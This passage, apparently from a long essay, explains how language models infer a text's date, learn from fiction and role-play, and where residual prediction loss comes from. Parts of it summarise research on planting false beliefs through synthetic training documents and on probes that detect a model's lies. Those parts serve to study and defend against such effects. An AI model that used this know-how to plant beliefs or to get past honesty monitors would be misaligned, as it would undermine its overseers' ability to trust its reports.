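summed over all possible dates. The two timelines supply the second factor. The first factor has to come from clues in the text, because most pages don't reliably state when someone wrote them.

### Dating an undated page

Suppose 5% of the passages that begin "Starlight reaches us through" were written before 1905, and 90% of these continue with "the ether", as do 2% of the later passages, perhaps because they quote older books. A predictor that can't infer the date gives "the ether" a probability of 6.4%. Its average loss on the old passages is 3.58 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for a predictor that knows the date. On the later passages, knowing the date reduces the average loss by only 0.03 bits.

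If the page spells "today" as "to-day", and this spelling is 100 times as common in the old passages as in the later ones, the probability that the page is old rises from 5% to 84%, and the probability of "the ether" rises to 76%. A spelling unrelated to physics is therefore strong evidence here of what the author believed about light.

Prices, names and verb tenses are also clues to when a text was written. An author who writes "in 2015 there will be" was almost certainly writing before the end of 2015. But the years a text mentions can be misleading, since a history book from 2020 may mention 1880 on every page.

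Some languages give fewer clues to a text's date than English does. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model only on Chinese texts composed before 1840. The files had no dates, and literary Chinese changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790. Liu first tried dating each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, but this rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When the resulting model was given the reign names of the Qing emperors up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next name, which came into use in 1851.

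### When the date stays unknown

Without clues to when a text was written, a predictor does best by mixing the claims of different periods, weighting each period by how much relevant text comes from it. Early work treated this mixing as a defect to fix. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that T5, a language model from Google, did poorly on facts that are true only for a limited time. Training it on news helped, and putting the date before each text helped it memorize such facts even better.

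*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated an "effective cutoff" for different parts of a model's training data by testing which version of a document the model predicts best. This date often differed drastically from the cutoff developers reported, because new web crawls contain many old pages and deduplication software misses near-copies of documents. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that Llama 2 mostly answered questions as if it were 2019, although its training data ran as late as 2022. This fits the idea that models favor claims that appear more often in their training data, since people had had three more years to write about the facts of 2019 than about those of 2022. Fine-tuning a model toward 2010 made it up to 2.8 times as good at giving that year's answers, which suggests that it had kept many of them.

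An ideal predictor is more likely to mix periods across separate answers than within a single answer. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, who the president was. One answer was Hoover, and another was Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. The second answer describes a time 70 years before the first, but it is internally consistent because both of its details fit the winter of 1860–61. Once an answer includes "Buchanan", nearly all the probability in the formula's first factor moves to dates around his presidency.

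The year a model gives when asked the date can differ from the period its prose resembles. Breen also asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. He traces the conversational version's Victorian manner to the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, that its developers used to train it to converse. But in *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked this version to write like an author from a particular year and found that its style was on average 12.6 years too late. They point out that talkie's training data probably contains more text from the later decades, when publishers produced more books.

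### Dates inside trained models

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found the same kind of split in models trained on the web. They gave 13 base models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and identified the first year for which present-tense and future-tense verbs were more likely than past-tense ones. On average, this year was within 10 months of the end of the training data. A method based on Cheng and colleagues' work was off by 2.7 years.

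When the researchers instead had base models complete sentences such as "The year is", the answers were scattered. Averages for two OLMo 2 models, whose training data ended in 2023, ranged from 2011 to 2016, and the most likely year had a probability of only about 5%. Weighting by quantity of text can explain both results. The answers are scattered because authors stating the current year wrote in many different years. The past tense dominates for almost every year up to the end of the data because most authors who mention a past year do so after it is over. Simple counts of years and tenses in the training text gave similar turning points.

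In the larger OLMo 2 model, a single direction in the activations controlled the tense. Replacing its value for one year with its value for another changed the verb to match. Telling models in the prompt that it was a different year changed the year in their answers in 94.6% of cases, but changed the tense to match in only 1.7%. An explicit date therefore influences a model's predictions less than the formula implies.

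Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a whole text, also carry information about when the text was written. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examined embeddings of speeches with known dates. An axis drawn between dated examples put other speeches from the same period in roughly the right order. It failed for speeches from before or after that period, so it may have tracked changes in language and topics within the period rather than time in general.

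The date a text was written is different from the time a model learned from it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages. Its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in order of training. In ordinary pretraining, this order contains almost no information about when authors wrote, because developers shuffle the documents. The order of training and the order of writing would match only if a model were trained on texts in order of publication.

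### Models whose training text stops early

Several groups have trained models only on text from up to a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists many of the earlier ones. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test forecasts with a model that wasn't trained on the outcome. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who helped build Ranke-4B, argues that no prompt can make a modern model fully forget what happened later.

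A model's knowledge rarely stops sharply at its cutoff date. After redating the books, Liu trained a new model and divided its loss on Chinese histories compiled after 1840 by a modern model's loss on them. The ratio was 0.88 for events of the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 for the last years covered, with no jump at the 1840 cutoff. It began rising before the cutoff because the court chronicles in the training text stop at 1820. In smaller models, adding later court records made the rise less steep.

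Facts from after a corpus's cutoff date can also leak into it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. Its loss on short descriptions of historical events was 1.24 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Yet it produced the correct statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The library catalog dated each journal by its first issue, so the corpus included later text about the new country from a series on American minerals that began in 1882.

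TypewriterLM also mixes periods within its date range. When asked what a train is, it described cars behind a locomotive, but it defined a coach as a covered vehicle on two wheels, drawn by two horses.

Training on old text makes a model better at predicting old text. Underwood and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. They measured which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability, with the correct answers taken from books and documents published between 1831 and 1930. On questions that required filling a gap in a passage, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and the modern model 18.2%. Some of that difference comes from style, since a modern model assigns higher probability to modern wording. On questions of knowledge and inference, many based on reference books and textbooks of the time, talkie scored 44.0% and the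 modern model 34.1%.

### Where the period was wrong

Models trained this way have no later text to correct the errors of their time. The developer of *GPT-1905*, a model trained on English text from before 1905, says its knowledge includes Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, which assumed an ether, but not special relativity or the photon. Göttlich and colleagues report that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably than prompted modern models do. Both accounts come from people who built such models. The knowledge scores above are better evidence, though they cover many questions on which the period's beliefs were right.

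A harder test is whether a model could correct the error on its own. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters whose astronomical training text placed the Earth at the center of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements about the Earth moving, but these never formed a coherent theory, and the paper attributes them mainly to chance recombinations of phrases. An earlier version, from before the astronomy training, made such statements more often. In this experiment, learning to predict geocentric astronomers' writing moved the model further from the truth, though a model this small can't show what a large one would do.

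The opinions these models learn are also those of people whose writing was published. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people predict talkie's judgments on contested moral questions. They caution that its answers don't establish what the population of the time believed.

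The training data of a model trained on the whole web includes both old claims and their replacements, and the model doesn't always distinguish them. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested six language models on German descriptions of weather from past centuries. All six overestimated the temperature, by an amount that varied with the era, and the paper concludes that they relied on modern expectations rather than the stated date. Part of the error may come from changes in what people called a severe frost.

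In other tests, modern models do use the date. Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI assistant, to answer as a particular kind of author would have at a particular time. When they attached the wrong author and date to each question, its score fell from 93.1% to 85.9% on knowledge and inference, and from 68.0% to 54.3% on writing a passage that fit the context. Assistants can also assert a historical figure's outdated beliefs with little change in what truth probes detect, as Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

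Next-token prediction rewards a model for retaining a superseded belief along with its date, even after the model has learned what replaced it. Suppose a predictor learned that light needs no medium and then gave the word "ether" a probability of 2% on every page. Its average loss on old passages about starlight would be 5.08 bits instead of 0.47. Storing the word and the year when physicists abandoned the ether takes roughly 24 bits, which is less than the predictor would save over six recognizably old passages.

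## Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play

Fiction can teach a model about the real world as well as grammar and style, even though a novelist, unlike the writer of an outdated page, doesn't mean to describe that world. In most novels, kettles boil, trains run late and widows inherit houses. Writers leave most of a story's world unstated and count on readers to fill it in from the real one.

### What is true in a story

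In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) defined truth in a story using the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if it is true in whichever of those worlds differ least from ours. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan later described a similar rule for readers, the principle of minimal departure. As *possible worlds* explains, readers imagine a fictional world as being like the actual one, changing only what the text requires. If a story mentions a winged horse, they picture an ordinary horse with wings.

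Lewis's second version replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. The two versions differ where those beliefs are false. Suppose a novelist whose whole country thinks bats are blind writes about a bat flying into a lamplit room. The bat can see the lamp under the first version but not under the second. The novelist will describe a blind bat, so a predictor does better using the second version.

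Sometimes neither the facts nor the author's beliefs predict the text. A thriller writer may know that a pistol with a silencer is still loud but describe the shot as a soft cough because that is the convention in thrillers.

In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis adds that a storyteller normally pretends to be telling the truth about things he knows. Fiction therefore keeps the chain from world to belief to text, but the world is invented and the narrator pretends to know it. A predictor can reuse much of what it has learned from honest reports when predicting fiction, but a single sentence from a novel may look exactly like one from a report.

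Minimal departure has exceptions. *Fictional truth* defends a version of it, the reality principle, but quotes the philosopher Stacie Friend's view that it "cannot be a universal inference rule". A real girl would be astonished if a wolf spoke to her in the woods, but a girl in a fairy tale just answers. These exceptions matter less for prediction than for philosophy, because a predictor can learn the conventions of fairy tales separately, and a rule that usually holds still improves its predictions.

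### A short passage, word by word

Here is an invented opening to a ghost story:

> Isla's grandfather drowned in January. On the last night of June he walked up the beach at Oban and knocked at her door. It was past ten and still light. The dog growled. "You're dripping," said Isla, and she fetched him a towel.

The table gives invented probabilities for some of the words, for a predictor with and without the knowledge in the second column.

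| Words | Knowledge that helps | Source of the knowledge | Without it | With it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| still light | Scotland has long summer evenings | Real world | 1/16 | 1/2 | 3 |
| growled | Dogs in ghost stories notice the dead | Genre | 1/64 | 1/8 | 3 |
| dripping | The grandfather drowned | Story | 1/4,096 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Isla | She is the one at the door | Story | 1/4,096 | 1/2 | 11 |
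| towel | Wet people need drying | Real world | 1/512 | 1/4 | 7 |

Real facts save 10 of the 30 bits here, even though the passage describes something impossible. If the story were set in Lagos, where the sun sets around seven, it would be dark by ten, and a predictor would need to have learned that too. The sources also overlap, since a predictor can infer "dripping" from the drowning only if it has learned that seawater soaks clothes.

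The passage alone does not show that the light summer evenings in Scotland are real and the dead grandfather's return is not. A model has to learn that from other text, such as travel guides that mention the evening light and death notices with no later report of the person returning.

### Hypotheticals, satire and role-play

Hypotheticals describe what would follow if one fact were different. "If the Moon vanished, the tides would" should continue with "shrink" rather than "disappear", because the Sun also raises tides. No one has recorded the tides of a moonless Earth, so a predictor that hasn't memorized a similar discussion has to model what causes tides. Training on such text can reward modeling causes more than training on a tide table does.

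Thought experiments also change only some facts about the world. Bender and Koller's octopus is impossibly clever, but it still lives in the sea and has never encountered a bear. Satire likewise leaves the facts surrounding the joke unchanged. An article in which a senator proposes to abolish Mondays will probably give the senator's correct party and state, and the joke depends on what readers already think of the senator.

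Role-play on a forum has two layers, the character's beliefs and the player's. A player who writes as a starship captain may know that the first officer is a traitor while the captain doesn't. The player writes the captain's words from the captain's beliefs but directs the plot from their own. The player may also add a note in brackets about the real world, such as that dinner is ready.

In all these cases, readers know how to take the text from a cue, such as a title page, the word "suppose" or the name of a satirical site. A model's training text doesn't always include that cue, because developers often split books into pieces and people paste satire into comment sections without its source.

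Suppose a passage from the middle of a novel in which Germany won the Second World War describes a governor of New York who reports to Berlin. A predictor assigns a 1% probability to the passage coming from such a novel. It gives "Berlin" a probability of 50% if the passage does come from one and 0.1% if it doesn't. Its loss on "Berlin" is 7.4 bits, compared with 1 bit if its input had included the cover.

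Training can reduce this loss by teaching the model to recognize the novel, or by making "Berlin" more likely after any mention of the governor. The second change would raise the loss on many ordinary pages about New York. But if the novel makes the same claim about a village that no other text mentions, the model may simply store the claim, because doing so would not raise the loss elsewhere.

The opposite mistake is to apply a story's rules to a factual question, as GPT-3 did when it recommended inviting a vampire in.

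### How much fiction models read

Creative writing makes up only about 1.9% of web text, but developers also add books to the training data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. That is a share of the books, not of all the tokens. Novels made up about a quarter of the training text for BERT, a model Google developed in 2018 to fill in missing words.

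Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and one on a mix that was a quarter novels. The second version's loss was 1.03 bits per word lower on unseen novels. It was 0.23 bits higher on unseen Wikipedia articles, as expected, since that version was trained on less of Wikipedia. On those articles, it was still better at predicting pronouns and words such as "know", "want" and "could". Some of its worst results relative to the first version were on names such as Michelle and Ronnie. The model seems to have learned more from novels about how people think and talk than about particular people, although much of the gain on novels must come from style.

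### Training on invented documents

Models sometimes treat a concept as real even when they can recognize that it is made up. According to *Shared Imagination* (2024), models of that time could often identify a made-up scientific concept when asked about it directly, but still answered exam questions about it.

It is harder to establish what a model learns from invented text that isn't labeled as invented. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write them up as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web-like documents. They trained base models on a mix of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. But the models also improved, by slightly less, on questions about invented events that the researchers had left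 out of training. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the kinds of things GPT-4o makes up.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested whether marking documents as fiction stops Qwen3-8B, a small model, from treating their claims as true. One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. The marked documents had strongly worded notices before and after the text. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as false or fictional.

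| Training | Sheeran's medal | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as fiction | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unmarked documents, edited updates | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices made almost no difference, except perhaps for the dentist, where the marked documents did worse. In the last row, Penman used a small separate network to edit the updates that training makes to the model's internal numbers. This network was trained on Qwen's own answers to prompts that labeled the material as fictional. Qwen could therefore represent the claims as fiction, but ordinary training on marked documents didn't lead it to do so.

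In another version, the edited updates taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted the claims as a test. The model stored this source along with the claims. It named Redwood in 79% of the answers in which it rejected the claims about the dentist, and never in answers to neutral questions.

One kind of framing worked without edited updates. Slocum and colleagues' labels on planted documents had mostly failed, but they also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated those claims as true. The researchers suggest that the model tied what it learned to the role. A simpler explanation is that the instruction listed the false claims, so the model could copy them and there was little need to store them. But some of the failed labels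 had also summarized the false claims, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

These experiments are a hard test of whether models can learn from fiction without treating it as true, because the planted documents read like news or reference works apart from the notices. A novel, by contrast, is recognizable as fiction on almost every page from its dialogue, pacing and access to people's thoughts.

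Results with well-known fiction are more encouraging, because models seem to keep stories they know separate from facts better than they do unfamiliar inventions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models lists of a hundred statements, then asked whether a true statement not on the list was correct. Some lists came from fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The lists with invented names generally led models to abandon more of their true beliefs, often over half.

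### Lie detectors and characters

When a model plays a character who is wrong about the world, its activations may still contain the answer it would normally give. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes can find that answer. The models in this study produced the false statements themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had supplied them in their tests of historical role-play.

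The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters: five kinds of people who exist today, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each character had about a hundred yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 answers. If a model gave the same answer consistently as an ordinary assistant, that answer counted as its default belief, and an answer that contradicted it counted as a lie.

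In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the character's prompt. In the second, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt so that only the answers differed.

The paper compares a new probe with eight earlier ones, one of them in two versions, and reports how well each ranked honest answers above lies. The table converts these scores into failure rates, the share of pairs in which the probe rated the lie as more honest. Guessing would fail 50% of the time.

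| What the probe learned from | Llama, separate prompts | Llama, same prompt | Gemma 3, same prompt | Gemma 4, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 2% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 9% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| True and false statements in a chat | 10% | 12% | 33% | 79% |
| True and false statements as plain text | 37% | 39% | 18% | 37% |
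| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 8% | 18% | 80% | 45% |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 14% | 56% | 39% | 39% |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | 6% | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 10% | 67% | 41% | 83% |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 45% | 68% | 88% | 8% |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 80% | 35% | 50% | 53% |

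The "Did you lie?" probe made no errors on Gemma 4 with separate prompts but failed on 83% of pairs with the same prompt. It can't have been detecting only whether an answer contradicted the model's default belief, because the answers were the same in both tests.

In another experiment, the researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". On Llama, all the earlier probes except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?" ranked the wrong answer above the correct one in 61% to 97% of pairs. One cause seems to be that they had partly learned to detect obedience, which usually accompanies truth in an assistant's answers. The new probe made no errors on this test. Its training included orders to give the wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicted truth.

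The new probe's results are good evidence that a model can keep its usual answer available while it speaks for someone who disagrees, much as Maia-2 represented threats that it predicted weak players would miss. But the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so its answers to the remaining questions always matched the truth. The test therefore can't show whether the probe detects the truth or the assistant's usual answer.

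The new probe did worst on fictional characters in all three models. With the same prompt, it failed on 11% of the wizard's pairs on Llama and 31% on Gemma 3. One of the wizard's questions was whether a winged horse is a living animal. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about consistent fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are deeply entangled with facts about the real one. Minimal departure would add to the problem, because the wizard's Britain is mostly the real Britain, and a model can use the same knowledge to predict text about either.

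## What the remaining prediction loss consists of

Even a model that knows how ghost stories work can't be sure that a drowned grandfather will come back in June rather than May, so a very strong model still has some prediction loss, called the residual loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the loss of many open models on web pages collected in August 2026, a date chosen to limit overlap with the models' training data. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.48 bits per byte (a byte is usually one character of English text). At 4.7 bytes per token, that is 2.26 bits per token, or about 2,260 bits per thousand tokens. The leading companies have stronger models, whose loss is probably somewhat lower.

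### What the context leaves open

In symbols, a model's average loss (a constant plus a penalty for mismatched probabilities) is

loss = H(T | C) + average of D(p ‖ q).

Here T is the next token, C is the context, p is the true probabilities of the next token in that context, and q is the model's probabilities. H(T | C) is the loss of an ideal predictor, which researchers call the irreducible loss. D(p ‖ q) is the penalty, and its average is the reducible loss. For the overconfident model in the example about bats, the irreducible loss was 0.81 bits and the reducible loss was 0.33 bits.

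The irreducible loss depends on what the context contains. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the irreducible loss into a part that more context could resolve and a subjective part that it couldn't. Neither part shrinks with a larger model or more training text. But a predictor with outside information, such as the author's diary or an almanac of facts that no web page contains, could get below the irreducible loss.

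Researchers can measure some of the reducible loss directly. If copies of a model trained from different random starting values disagree about the next token, at least one of them must be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities from three copies of a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which lowered the loss by 0.08 bits per token, or about 8% of the reducible loss by their estimate. Averaging removes errors that differ between copies, much as a majority vote removes scattered errors among authors, but it can't remove errors that all the copies share.

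### The constant in scaling laws

To estimate the irreducible loss, researchers train models of many sizes and extend the trend. The usual formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. Researchers choose the constants E, A, B, a and b to fit their results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and leave E. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models in 2022. They interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, according to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026).

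They estimated E at 1.69 nats (2.44 bits) per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and obtained 2.62 bits, with a standard error of 0.04. The original fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. The table applies both fits to a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, like DeepMind's Chinchilla.

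| Fit | Irreducible loss in bits per token | Reducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.44 | 0.33 | 2.77 |
| 2024 | 2.62 | 0.23 | 2.85 |

The two fits' totals differ by only 3%, but the second fit's reducible loss is almost a third lower. Estimates of how much a model still has to learn are therefore much less certain than measurements of its loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a related formula to five families of models and estimated the irreducible loss on the August 2026 pages at 2.15 bits per token, with a range from 1.76 to 2.26. The fit allowed values up to 2.38, but they capped the range at 2.26 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. That model's reducible loss would then be 0.11 bits per token, with a range from almost zero to 0.50.

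All these figures are extrapolations, and very different curves can fit the same results. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method found. They extended these to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

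The results also depend on which formula is fitted. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the irreducible loss term E when fitting results from six Pythia models changes the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the usual formula, which gives a substantial irreducible loss for code, with another that puts it near zero. The paper supports the lower value by arguing that a long enough context is unique, so it has only one continuation. This argument is weak, because an author who wrote a unique page could still have continued it differently.

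E also depends on the text. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had a loss of 0.57 bits per byte on the August 2026 pages but 0.69 on web pages from 2019. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the loss per token, because longer tokens are harder to guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 2.26 bits per token is below both the 2022 and the 2024 estimates of E, but this doesn't prove the estimates wrong, because they came from different text and a different tokenizer.

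A tokenizer can also shift loss from some words to others. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a larger vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. Total loss fell because frequent words account for most of it. *SuperBPE* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with its tokenizer had slightly higher loss per byte but scored better on many tasks. The model made fewer predictions with very high or very low loss.

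### Which tokens stay hard

Tokens can be hard to predict for several reasons.

| Kind of token | Example | What would help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between equivalent wordings | "She began" or "She started" | The author's habits |
| Private circumstances | The name of a blogger's sister | The author's life |
| Facts about the world | The longest river in France | Geography |
| Reasoning steps | The product of 17 and 24 | Doing the calculation |

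Names and numbers can belong to almost any of these groups. The amount on a plumber's bill is a private circumstance, the boiling point of ethanol is a fact about the world, and the total of a column of figures has to be calculated.

If authors are equally likely to write "began" and "started", the choice adds one bit to the loss of even an ideal predictor. If one author writes "began" 90% of the time, a predictor that knows this has an average loss of 0.47 bits on the choice. It can learn the habit from earlier pages by the same author or earlier parts of a long document. The sister's name may add 10 bits the first time it appears but almost nothing afterwards, because it is already on the page.

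In a calculation, the context already determines the answer, so any remaining loss is reducible, as it is with program output. More facts or more information about the author would not reduce it.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes how to sort tokens without hand labeling by comparing a small model with a large one. If the small model is uncertain about a token and the large one is confident, the token was predictable, and the small model lacked some knowledge or skill. If both are uncertain, the method provisionally treats the token as unpredictable, though a still larger model might predict it. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that both kinds of uncertainty, from the model's limitations and from unpredictable text, vary greatly from token to token.

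Better models don't always improve most on the hardest tokens. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models that differed in the scale of their random initial weights, sorting tokens into ten groups by the models' average loss. The better model improved most on moderately to highly difficult tokens, which the paper describes as requiring reasoning and information from the context. It improved less on the hardest group, which was mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. Those models didn't differ in size, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found something similar across Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Copies of the larger models disagreed less with each other, and the disagreement shrank faster on easy tokens than on hard ones.

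The loss on a single token can also fall abruptly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) trained models on an artificial task with one correct answer per question. The loss on each answer stayed near the level of guessing and then dropped quickly, at a different time for each answer. Averaged over many answers, the loss fell smoothly. If models learn from ordinary text in the same way, a small fall in the average loss could include large improvements on a few facts or skills.

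### How people compare

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter. He estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, based on how many guesses people needed when they could see the previous 100 letters. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead and estimated about 1.3 bits.

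DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.48 bits per byte, below Shannon's whole range, even though it also had to predict capital letters and punctuation, which Shannon left out. The comparison is loose because the model read different text and usually had much more than 100 letters of context.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), sixty people guessed the next token in random web passages. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice made little difference.

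People who don't know how a tokenizer splits words are at a disadvantage in this game. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that models may win because they can store more general knowledge than people can.

Language models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's prediction loss. Fifty-four participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small GPT-2 model, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. Their estimated loss was higher than the small GPT-2's. The researchers caution that this may be partly because people are bad at stating probabilities, and that some participants found the scoring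 confusing.

People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did, which is consistent with the results. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to assign a suitable probability to every continuation that other authors might choose.

### Bits left for facts and for authors

The estimate below covers how much of the remaining loss a predictor could remove if it knew all the facts, and how much if it knew everything about the author. It starts from 2,260 bits per thousand tokens. Here, "the facts" means anything a complete reference work could settle, including recent events. Knowing the author means knowing their beliefs, habits, plans and private life, but not the exact words they are about to write.

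The make-up of web text suggested earlier that 1% to 13% of its tokens depend on a specific fact, with the lower half more likely. Two other sources give similar shares:

- *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) describes a training mix in which 58.4% of documents were high in factual knowledge. If 4% to 18% of the tokens in such documents depend on a fact, as estimated for Wikipedia, that is 2% to 11% of the whole mix.
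- *CHERRY* (2026) counts 15% to 20% of the tokens in a model's training answers as decisive and 41% of those as factual, which is 6% to 8% of all tokens. Answers written for an assistant are probably denser in facts than web pages are.

| Per thousand tokens | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that depend on a fact | 10 | 50 | 130 |
| Loss on each of these, in bits | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Share of that loss that the facts would remove | 25% | 50% | 70% |
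| **Bits saved by knowing the facts** | **5** | **75** | **455** |
| Loss on all other tokens, in bits | 2,240 | 2,110 | 1,610 |
| Share of that loss that knowing the author would remove | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Further bits saved by knowing the author** | **224** | **528** | **805** |

All the inputs except the number of factual tokens are assumptions. The central case assumes a loss of 3 bits per factual token, slightly above the average, because names and figures are hard to predict but a strong model has already memorized the well-known ones. It also assumes that knowing the facts would remove only half of this loss, since the model would still have to predict which fact the author will mention, how they will phrase it, and whether they will get it wrong. The calculation ignores any help that knowing the facts would give in predicting other tokens, such as the verb in a sentence about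 a volcano.

The last percentage, 25%, is the least certain. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) examines what a language model gains from an author's earlier writing. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the star ratings of business reviews. Giving it the author's earlier reviews raised its score from 70.9 to 74.4 out of 100, so those reviews contained information about the author's opinion that the new review lacked. Earlier reviews could also mislead the model, which predicted one star for a four-star review full of praise by a customer who usually complained. The researchers report that a smaller model from 2022 predicted text better with such context, but they don't give the gain in bits, so the 25% is little more than a guess.

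In the central case, knowing the author would reduce the loss by about 600 bits per thousand tokens, compared with 75 for knowing the facts. The 600 bits include the 75, because most facts affect the text only through what the author believes. About 1,660 bits would remain, mostly from choices the author hasn't yet made and reasoning the model can't do in time.

The order reverses if the high figures for facts are right and knowing the author would remove only 10% of the loss on other tokens. Knowing the facts would then reduce the loss by 455 bits, and also knowing the author would reduce it by only another 161. This would require factual tokens to be both common and poorly predicted, which is unlikely in a model that has memorized most of the popular facts.

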